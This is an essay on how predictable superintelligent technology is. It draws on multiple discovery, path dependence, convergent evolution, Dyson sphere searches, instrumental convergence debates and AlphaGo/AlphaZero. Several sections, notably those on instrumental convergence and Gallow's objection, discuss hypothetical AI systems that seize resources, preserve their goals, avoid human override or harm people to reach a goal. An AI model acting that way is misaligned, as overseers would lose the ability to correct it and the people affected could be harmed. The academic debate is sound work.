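Many inventions and discoveries were made by several people at about the same time. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?", including calculus, the telegraph and natural selection. In 1961, Robert Merton, who had studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, argued that these were the normal pattern, since many scientists who seem to have worked alone had only beaten rivals who then gave up. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a similar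 conclusion about patents in "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and Joseph Swan was making light bulbs in England at about the same time as Thomas Edison in America.

The inventors in these lists often agreed on function but much less on design. In 1837, William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented a telegraph that used electric currents to point five needles at letters on a board. Samuel Morse was working on one that needed a single circuit and marked a moving strip of paper. Two kinds of photography became public in 1839. Louis Daguerre's produced a single image on a silvered plate, while Henry Fox Talbot was developing a paper-based method that led to negatives, from which any number of copies could be made. Someone in 1830 could have correctly predicted electrical messages but would have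 had no good way to predict which of the two telegraph designs would be used.

Multiple discoveries are also weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples would go untouched, 368 would attract one person, 184 would attract two and 61 would attract three. Merton and Barber had found 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. These counts are about what we would expect if scientists chose at random among the discoveries within reach and missed more than a third of them. The match is close partly because Price could choose how many apples to imagine. His model also predicts only about four discoveries with five or more discoverers, whereas Merton and Barber found 17, which suggests that some discoveries were much more obvious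 than others.

The inventors were not really independent, either. Alessandro Volta described the electric battery in 1800, and Hans Christian Ørsted reported in 1820 that a current moves a compass needle. Cooke, Wheatstone and Morse all built on that work, and all lived in countries where railways, merchants and newspapers would pay for fast messages. When people with the same knowledge and customers produce the same invention, it is hard to say how much of the similarity was due to the problem itself.

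The peoples of the Americas make a better test, because they had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years. They developed farming, cities, calendars and writing. In Mexico they put wheels on small clay animals but didn't build carts, probably because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. The Incas kept records for an empire of millions on knotted cords. Their goals were often similar to those of societies elsewhere, but their methods were less so. All these inventors had human hands, brains and appetites, so the similarity is weak evidence about a mind without them. An AI system that learned from human writing would at least share our knowledge, so its first inventions might resemble ours more than an alien's would.

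### When early choices last

Path dependence occurs when early choices or accidents determine which of several workable technologies prevails. The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard its best-known example in 1985. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David thought a later layout by August Dvorak was better, citing US Navy experiments in which the extra speed had repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

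The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, and that each earlier sale of a technology makes it worth 1 point more to everyone. Buyers arrive in random order. Someone who prefers A will still buy B if

*n*_B − *n*_A > 10,

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers already sold. Once either technology is 11 sales ahead, every later buyer chooses it. This takes 121 sales on average, and each technology wins half the time. A forecaster who knew everything about both technologies and all the buyers' tastes could say that one would take over the market, but not which one.

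Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They pointed out that Dvorak had probably run the Navy experiments himself, and that a more careful government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. They also doubted that a much better technology would stay locked out for long, since anyone who could organise the switch would make money from it.

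Whether or not markets settle on bad technologies, a forecaster has a problem if chance decides between equally good ones, and this does happen. In the 1890s, Tokyo bought German generators that produced current at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that produced it at 60. Eastern and western Japan still use different frequencies, and both work well.

The buyers in Arthur's model consider only their own purchases. A superintelligence that controlled a whole industry could consider all future uses and switch technologies when the gain was large enough, so it should escape the most wasteful kinds of lock-in. It would still have good reason to keep a slightly inferior standard if switching would use more resources than it saved. Its first machines would also have to work with our factories, power grids and computer chips, so some accidents of human history would probably survive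 in its designs for a while. If two designs were equally good, greater intelligence would give it no reason to prefer either.

### Eyes, wheels and bacteria

Evolution provides a longer record, in which no lineage could read about another's success. By a common estimate, eyes have evolved independently at least forty times. The octopus and the vertebrates each ended up with a camera eye, which has one lens that throws an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a difference, on another page of the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In vertebrates, the nerves lie in front of those cells and leave the eye through a hole, which causes a blind spot. In the octopus they run behind, so there is no hole. The two lineages arrived at the same mechanism with different wiring. (They weren't completely independent, because animals inherited their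 light-sensitive proteins from common ancestors.)

Physics helps to explain why the camera eye keeps appearing in animals with sharp sight. Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, so an eye can't separate two points closer together than an angle of about λ/*D*, where λ is the wavelength of the light and *D* the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 2.5 millimetres wide, this is 0.0002 radians, or about a hundredth of a degree. An insect's compound eye consists of many tiny lenses that each point in a different direction. A lens 0.025 millimetres wide gives an image a hundred times coarser than ours. To match human sharpness in every direction, each lens would have to be 2.5 millimetres wide and point 0.0002 radians away from its neighbour, which makes the radius of the whole eye

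2.5 mm / 0.0002 = 12.5 metres.

Compound eyes and camera eyes both suit an animal that needs only a rough picture, but a large animal that needs a sharp one can't use a compound eye. Higher demands can therefore rule out designs, which is the best reason to expect very advanced technologies to resemble each other. The octopus and vertebrate eyes show that the details can still differ.

Wheels are a harder case for convergence. Archaea, a large group of single-celled organisms, swim with rotating propellers as bacteria do, but build theirs from unrelated proteins. No animal, however, moves on wheels and axles. Nerves and blood vessels can't easily cross a joint that turns endlessly, half a wheel is of little use, and few habitats are as flat as a road. The first two obstacles matter much less to an engineer, so the absence of wheeled animals is better evidence of how evolution searches than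 of which designs work. A superintelligence could avoid mistakes like the blind spot in the vertebrate eye, but it would also have more designs to choose from than evolution does.

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began a direct test with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all started from one ancestor and given the same food, a little glucose. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria typically grew about 70% faster than the ancestor, and many populations had mutations in the same genes. The liquid they grew in also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population became able to eat citrate. The other eleven still couldn't tens of thousands of generations later.

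Lenski's team had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could rerun it from different starting points. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that the ability to use citrate evolved again only in bacteria descended from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made it possible. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected much more strongly for citrate use by leaving *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, and obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some within a dozen generations. The bacteria's improvement on glucose was easy to predict in direction and rough size, but whether they evolved to use citrate depended on their history and on how much it would benefit them.

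### Dyson's inference

None of this evidence comes from a mind that developed apart from life on Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson gave astronomers a way to look for such evidence by deducing a technology from little more than a civilisation's growth. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, 40 trillion times the 10¹³ watts he assumed human industry used. If industry grew by 1% a year, then after about 3,150 years it would use as much power as the Sun gives off. Dyson concluded that a civilisation much older than ours might well be using most of its star's light.

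Dyson suggested taking Jupiter apart and spreading the material around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) gives Jupiter's mass as 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, which would supply about 1.8 tonnes for every square metre of the sphere. Dyson's phrase "spherical shell" caused lasting confusion. A solid shell would be unstable, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that Dyson soon told his critics he had meant a swarm of collectors in separate orbits. People still call any such swarm a Dyson sphere.

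Dyson's inference is unusually strong because it requires so few assumptions about the machines. A civilisation can store only a limited amount of energy, so unless it beams the rest away, nearly all the starlight it collects must eventually leave as heat, whatever it used the energy for. If the swarm absorbs a fraction α of the star's light, the star looks dimmer by that fraction and the same amount of power comes out as infrared. A complete swarm at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 278 kelvin (5°C) and would shine most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, endorses the view that collecting energy is reason enough to build a swarm, so a searcher needn't assume that anyone lives there.

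The inference still depends on continued growth and on a use for the energy. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, many different goals would give a civilisation a use for it. But a civilisation that stopped growing early would never need a star's whole output.

Even civilisations with the same use for the energy might build very different swarms. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, considers one that mainly wants to compute. Erasing one bit of information costs at least

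*k*_B*T* ln 2,

where *T* is the computer's absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 10 kelvin can therefore do thirty times as many such operations per joule as one at 300. But the power a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so getting rid of the same heat at 10 kelvin takes 30⁴, or 810,000, times the area. Wright's later analysis, as Garrett describes it, shows that a civilisation short of building material should put small, hot machines close to the star. One short of energy should put vast, cold ones far out, between about 100 and 3,000 times the Earth's distance for a star like the Sun. Both designs follow from the same physics, and Garrett thinks nobody can tell in advance which shortage a real civilisation would face.

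### Project Hephaistos

Astronomers have looked mostly for warm swarms. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), early studies found no likely swarm around any of 365 Sun-like stars within 25 parsecs (about 80 light years). Carrigan examined about 11,000 infrared sources across the sky and found only a few weak candidates, most of which looked like carbon-rich stars.

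The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) compared about five million stars within 300 parsecs with models of a star and a partial swarm. Seven stars, all M dwarfs (the small, dim, red stars that make up most of the Galaxy), gave off far more infrared than they should. In the third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars with weaker signals. They found that all ten were otherwise ordinary, and that those whose spectra they took showed none of the usual signs of a young star still surrounded by dust.

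A more mundane explanation was that distant dusty galaxies lay almost exactly behind the stars. The infrared data came from the WISE space telescope, whose images at the relevant wavelengths blur together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom produce steady radio signals that strong. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) showed in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

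Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other nine in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared glow and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. For the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) examined D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each had a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away that accounted for the extra infrared. A real swarm at the modelled temperature would have been within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, much too close for the telescope to separate the two.

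| Candidate | Modelled temperature of swarm | Modelled share of starlight | Evidence of a background source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 138 K | 8% | Suggestive: radio source nearby |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy seen by Webb |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy seen by Webb |
| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Active galaxy |
| H | 130 K | 10% | Marginal |
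| I | 99 K | 15% | None so far |
| J | 114 K | 6% | Marginal |

Candidate I is the only one without any sign of contamination, but that is little reason for excitement, because Candidate D had also passed the archival checks before Webb telescope observations revealed a galaxy beside it.

The original team thought background galaxies could explain only a minor fraction of the candidates. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. The 2024 paper applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives about two cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues explain that some of those stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives 60 cases. That figure is too high, since other checks would have rejected many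 of them, but it shows how easily coincidences can produce false candidates in a search for very rare objects.

### Searching whole galaxies

A civilisation that spread from star to star, surrounding stars with swarms of structures that absorb their light, might eventually dim a whole galaxy and make it glow in the infrared. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked for this in 129 nearby galaxies, each measured at 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the infrared. An earlier survey of about 100,000 objects used only infrared colours and, because of dusty galaxies, could not rule out swarms that covered less than 50% to 80% of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues instead modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and black hole together. Dust also hides starlight, but unlike a swarm close around its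 star, it reddens the light of glowing gas too.

To test the method, they added an artificial swarm signal of ten different strengths to each galaxy's data, along with a version that had none. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that used as little as 4% or 5% of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. If the method never missed, finding nothing in 129 galaxies would show with 95% confidence that fewer than

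1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

of such galaxies have one. After allowing for misses, Curtis and colleagues put the limit at 2.6% for warm swarms that take a quarter of a galaxy's starlight.

This limit combines two unknowns. Let *f* be the fraction of galaxies in which some civilisation has had time to spread widely, and *b* the fraction of those in which it has built swarms of this kind. The search shows only that

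*f* × *b* < 2.6%.

If civilisations have spread through half of all galaxies, no more than about 5% of them build such swarms, and Dyson's inference is very doubtful. If they have spread through only 1%, every one of them could have built swarms and the survey could easily have found nothing. Nobody knows *f*, so we can't conclude from the survey that a superintelligence wouldn't build a Dyson sphere. The result is evidence against the combined claim that advanced civilisations are common and usually collect starlight this way.

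Some designs would also hide a swarm from this search. Curtis and colleagues cite a suggestion that a patient civilisation would prefer small stars, which are numerous and last far longer than bright ones. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so a civilisation could enclose most of the stars and still intercept only a small share of the light. The searches around individual stars mainly detect material between about 100 and 600 kelvin, so they would miss Garrett's cold haloes too.

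A confirmed Dyson swarm would be better evidence of convergence than any list of human inventions, because its builders would not have shared our ancestry or learned from us. It would mean that at least one other kind of mind had found the same use for a star. We could tell from the infrared glow how much energy the builders used and how warm their machines were, but very little about what the machines looked like. Wright doubts that the glow alone could prove an object was artificial, and sees such objects mainly as good places to look for radio or laser signals.

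Garrett proposes looking next for cold swarms, starting with existing observations of nearby stars at longer wavelengths. These could in principle reveal about 10²⁰ watts of waste heat, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. If such searches also found nothing, a civilisation's choice between hot and cold machines would no longer be a good explanation for why nobody has detected its heat.

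## How much depends on goals rather than intelligence?

The builders of a Dyson swarm would need a use for a star's energy as well as the skill to collect it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we can infer very little about an agent's goals from its intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi.

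Bostrom allowed a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or equally easy to build.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, and a being could have that skill without seeing that counting sand is pointless. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan well, for example by arranging to have painful dental work on Tuesdays.

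*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different objection. It argues that animals evolved to learn and reason because this helped them survive, so what they learn depends on what they need, and intelligence and values were never fully separate. This is good evidence about how existing minds came to be, but it doesn't show that other kinds of mind are impossible. It does give forecasters a reason to treat some pairings of intelligence and goal as more probable than others.

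For a forecaster, the thesis splits a prediction such as an end to ageing into two parts:

P(cure) = P(whoever is in control wants it) × P(they achieve it, if they want it).

Greater intelligence raises only the chance of success for those who pursue a goal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the system or its owners want to end ageing. Raising their chance of success from 50% to 99% then raises the forecast from 30% to 59%, and no further intelligence can take it above 60%. A cure for everyone is less likely still, because the owners might keep the treatment for themselves or for people who can pay. Predicting a utopian technology therefore requires predicting goals and institutions as well as ability.

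### One factory and three goals

Suppose three equally intelligent systems each have a factory that can make almost anything cheaply and with atomic precision. The first system's goal is a flourishing civilisation of happy people. The second's is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The third's is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible.

The first system might make houses, water filters and medicines. It would have to find out what people like and check that nothing it put into their bodies harmed them. The second would make processors, memory to hold the digits, and equipment to power and cool them. Its computers might be useful only for multiplying enormous numbers. The third would build a fortress around the button, then fill it with energy stores, spare parts and repair machines. All three could develop a cure for ageing equally easily, but only the first would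 have a use for one.

Two systems with the goal of curing cancer could also pursue it very differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to find a cure as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that AI systems no longer understand instructions so crudely. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused to infect anyone and explained why. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do, but it suggests that a system trained on human writing can at least recognise the unstated parts of a request.

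Bostrom thought people could sometimes predict a superintelligence's goals from what its designers wanted, if the designers were competent enough to build those goals in. An uploaded mind might keep the goals of the person it came from. For cases where neither clue helps, he looked for means that would serve nearly every goal.

### Pipes and cables

The pi calculator, the button keeper and the builder of a happy civilisation all need energy, materials and computing power. They illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Similarly, hospitals, armies and film studios all buy electricity, though they use it for different purposes.

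Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* applies the thesis to the example of the alien machine with its pipes and superconducting cables. Many different goals would require moving materials and power, so explorers who found the machine could be confident that someone had built it, even without knowing its purpose. Arbital claims that the best way to carry power would probably be much the same for a maker of diamonds and a maker of paperclips, but it doesn't claim that superconductors are the best way.

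However, recognising a machine requires much less convergence than predicting one. Suppose that only 1% of possible goals would lead an advanced civilisation to build superconducting cables, and that nature produces something similar on one planet in a billion. Finding the cables is then ten million times more likely if there were builders than if there weren't, so the explorers' conclusion is very safe. But someone who knew only that an advanced civilisation lived there should have given it a 1% chance of using such cables.

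Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, doubts that alien technology would be so easy to recognize. The Wolfram Institute paper *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* describes technology as whatever people harness for human purposes, so an electrical storm on another planet becomes technology once someone uses it to charge a battery. On this view, explorers could overlook an alien machine because they saw no purpose in it. This is a reasonable concern about very strange devices, but it matters less for pipes and cables, whose immediate function is clear even if their final purpose isn't.

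The best way to carry power can also depend on the goal. Suppose a superconducting line would save 40 megawatts compared with a copper one, but making it would take an extra 10¹⁶ joules. It would repay that energy after

10¹⁶ / (4 × 10⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. The button keeper, which plans for billions of years, would choose the superconductor. A system with a one-year task would choose copper, however intelligent it was. Convergence on a particular machine is therefore most likely among agents that want a great deal of something for a very long time.

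Bostrom argued that even modest goals might lead to enormous projects. A system with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, since each check would make it slightly more certain. This argument holds only if the system's goals give it no reason to limit its use of resources. Arbital accepts that a system with a limited task and a penalty for affecting the world too much would use only what it needed.

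Arbital also warns that a means isn't convergent just because it is better than nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. "Acquire resources" is broad enough to be hard to improve on, whereas "mine resources with pickaxes" isn't. Bostrom similarly predicted what a superintelligence's factories could do without specifying the mechanism. He thought an unopposed superintelligence with almost any goal would find a use for molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable".

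### Gallow's objection

Bostrom argued that because certain things would help with most goals, intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much of their lives and would probably fail. A system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to develop better technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

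Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence, called Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. To model this ignorance, Gallow gives each possible world a random score for how much Sia would like it. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one is to develop a technology and the other is to ignore it.

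Sia becomes slightly more predictable when it has more than two options. Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome and two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. If Sia's scores for the worlds follow a bell curve, it will choose the certain outcome about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. A gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of a single world. Since Sia chooses only the best option, the cases where the certain outcome is terrible don't offset the cases where it is excellent.

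Sia also tends to keep its present desires and to leave itself more choices for later. If it can take the first of five prizes or wait for one of the others, it will wait four times out of five, because the first has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite. This bias towards more choices isn't a desire to survive, since it would make Sia more likely to play Russian roulette if each round gave it another choice and the safe option ended the game. Gallow found no general bias towards better technology or more resources, and suggests that new technology may even leave more to chance.

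These results rely heavily on scoring each world independently, so knowing that Sia loved a world with a thousand paperclips wouldn't help us predict whether it would like one with a thousand and one. Sia might also dislike cables. Arbital considers goals that a short computer program could describe, most of which have more of a pattern. Gallow warns against judging by the few goals that come easily to mind, because people may project their own desires onto an alien intelligence. But people train AI systems to do particular jobs, so neither random scores nor random programs are a good model of the goals these systems will have. Gallow acknowledges this concern and sets it aside.

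Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's thesis. Any agent that cares what happens will want a technology that preserves everything it could already do and slightly improves its chance of bringing about any result it might choose. More energy or computing power comes close to this, but nearly every real choice means giving something up.

When two technologies give an agent different abilities, there may be no way to say which it would want. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a case that can be pictured as a choice between two machines. A shield lets the agent rule out any one of ten possible outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely. A booster lets the agent make any one of the ten three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25% chance.

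| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the shield | With the booster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dreads one outcome and likes the other nine | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome and no other | 11% | 25% |

The first agent wants the shield and the second wants the booster. Neither machine is better for agents in general, so we can't predict which one an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

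Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts more if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would put almost any goal within its reach, and less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. This matches Bostrom's emphasis on a superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

A forecaster also needs to know how far an agent would go. Thorstad points out that most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Similarly, a system that wants more energy could build a solar farm or enclose the Sun. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent's incentive to avoid human override doesn't depend on assuming random goals, so this part of Gallow's criticism doesn't apply. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

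### Deep Utopia and Radical Abundance

On his page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and powers it brings. Human effort would then serve no practical purpose, and he asks what would give life meaning. Because Bostrom assumes this good outcome, the book isn't evidence that it will happen, and the danger of a hostile AI doesn't refute the book.

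A benevolent system might leave some of its abilities unused if people value doing some things for themselves. Someone who wants to climb a mountain, for example, doesn't want a helicopter to the top. Such a system's technology would look less advanced than it could be.

Drexler's *Radical Abundance* predicts that with full molecular nanotechnology, most people would feel they had enough, and nations would have little reason to compete for resources or export markets. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson accepts much of what the book says about production, including that the technology would bring the cost of making one more item close to that of the energy, cooling and raw materials. But he calls the predictions about people and nations wishful thinking. He says most economists gave up long ago on the idea that people stop wanting more, and that those with less energy, fewer materials or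 worse designs would still be poor by comparison.

Cheap manufacturing also leaves many prices unchanged. If a household spends 30% of its income on manufactured goods and these become free, it can buy at most 43% more of everything else at the old prices. It can't get 43% more land in the city centre if everyone else is bidding for the same land. One commenter on Hanson's post said they would rather have lived in 1970, when goods were more expensive but houses and college were cheaper. Population growth could also use up the gains. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, so if the population doubled every 25 years, output per person would return to its original level after about 250 years.

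Hanson's argument is strong against the idea that people will be satisfied, but weaker against Drexler's claim about conflict. People can want more and still have less reason to fight over a particular metal, and Hanson agrees that demand for rare elements would fall relative to other materials. A greater difficulty is that Drexler's peaceful world depends on broad access to the new factories, but he also warns that unrestricted access would give terrorists unpredictable weapons, so someone would have to decide who could make what. Bostrom notes that even a world government might avoid a useful technology that made it too easy to rebel or build weapons of mass destruction. The same assemblers could therefore lead to abundance, strict rationing or a ban.

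### AI as a set of services

Much of this debate assumes a single system with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) proposed replacing this picture with one based on the AI systems people had built. In his services model, superhuman ability comes from many systems that each do a limited job, including developing better systems. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about Drexler's report, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate. It might know hundreds of languages and handle puns that work in several at once, but it would still be a translation app.

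Suppose a city wants cheaper electricity. One AI service proposes designs, another looks for faults, a third estimates the costs, and officials choose among the results. The services might be far better engineers than any human, but the budget, the voters and the law would determine whether the city got a reactor, a solar farm or nothing. A forecaster in this case should study what people will pay for and what governments will allow, which is more familiar work than guessing what an alien mind wants. Some customers will want weapons, so a good result still isn't guaranteed.

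Drexler still expects advanced nanotechnology under this model. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, an issue of his newsletter, he argues that design by AI will determine how fast the field advances along the route that starts with proteins, though he still considers that route long. He expects the results to include cheaper spacecraft, faster computers and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many different customers would want some of these products, so human demand can make a technology predictable much as instrumental convergence does.

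The services model is less useful if people choose to build systems that act on their own. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that our intuitions about intelligence mislead us because every intelligence we have known came from evolution. Tarsney agrees that a language model by itself isn't much of an agent, but points out that people can already build one into a system that makes plans and carries them out, and expects them to build more of these systems because they can replace human workers. A company that uses one saves effort by leaving some decisions to it. Even city officials who approve every project can choose only among the designs they see, so a service that never proposed a solar farm would influence what the city built without wanting anything.

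## Do AI systems find designs that people would not?

AI systems have already produced game moves, circuits and scientific instruments that look very unlike human work. A very capable system can produce strange designs, but a weak one can also surprise us by searching where people don't usually look. Yudkowsky suggests that this could explain most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. People sometimes treat the designs as a preview of a superintelligence's technology, which would be reasonable if they were strange because the systems were so capable.

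Comparing the cases requires some measure of strangeness. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe two that computer scientists often use. One is surprisal,

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability that an observer gave to an event beforehand. A coin that lands heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a one-in-10,000 event has 13.3. The other, Bayesian surprise, is the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. A page of random letters has a huge surprisal, because nobody could have guessed it, but it leaves the reader's beliefs almost unchanged. Both measures depend on who is looking, so a design that astonishes one generation of engineers may bore the next.

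### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make this move.

The program could make such an estimate because it had first learned to imitate people. Its designers trained it on 100,000 games by top amateurs and then had it play against itself (Quanta Magazine, 2017). During a game it also searched through possible continuations, and this search could favour a move that the program had rated as unlikely for a person to play.

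The 1-in-10,000 figure shows very little by itself. The board had more than 300 empty points, and professionals would never consider most of them, so almost any blunder would have been just as improbable. Move 37 was remarkable because it was also good. People can evidently find such moves too, since two games later Lee played one that AlphaGo rated about equally improbable, and it helped him win his only game of the match.

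### Programs that never saw a human game

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, knew only the rules and learned entirely from games against itself. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of more than 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the version that beat Lee, according to DeepMind (2017). Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points higher should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a win as 1. A lead of 1,300 points gives 0.9994, or about one loss in 1,800 games.

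Despite this lead, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list capturing races, endgame play and common corner sequences among the things it learned. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but the program learned them only much later in its training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it first adopted human corner sequences and later came to prefer variants that professionals had not played.

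Silver's team also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played much worse. The team inferred that AlphaGo Zero might have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play" (quoted in Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*). Since the networks shared a design, the difference came from their training.

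Human Go players were already moving towards the style of AI programs before they had one to copy. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, a program like AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as the players increasingly often in later games. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public.

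In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program. They took more than 100 concepts, such as king safety, and tried to predict each concept's value in a position from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions. If the sum also predicts the value in new positions, the network has computed something close to that concept. They repeated the test throughout training to compare weaker and stronger versions of the same system.

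Before training, AlphaZero's network was random and contained little trace of most human chess concepts. With training, the relative values it placed on the pieces approached those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. But its agreement with the measure of threats in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, first rose and then fell as AlphaZero got stronger. The fall could mean that AlphaZero moved away from the conventional view of threats, or only that it stored the same idea in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can't detect.

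During training, the variety in AlphaZero's first moves in chess fell from the equivalent of an even choice among 20 moves to an even choice among seven after a million training steps. First moves in recorded human games became more varied over time, from the equivalent of 1.3 moves between 1400 and 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century.

Versions of AlphaZero with the same amount of training could also play differently. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting points and compared how likely each version was to choose various replies to the Ruy Lopez chess opening.

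| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Many experts consider the first two replies equally good, yet each version of AlphaZero strongly preferred one of them. Someone who knew exactly how strong AlphaZero was couldn't have predicted which reply a version would prefer. Path dependence can therefore arise within a single learner, without the influence of buyers or users.

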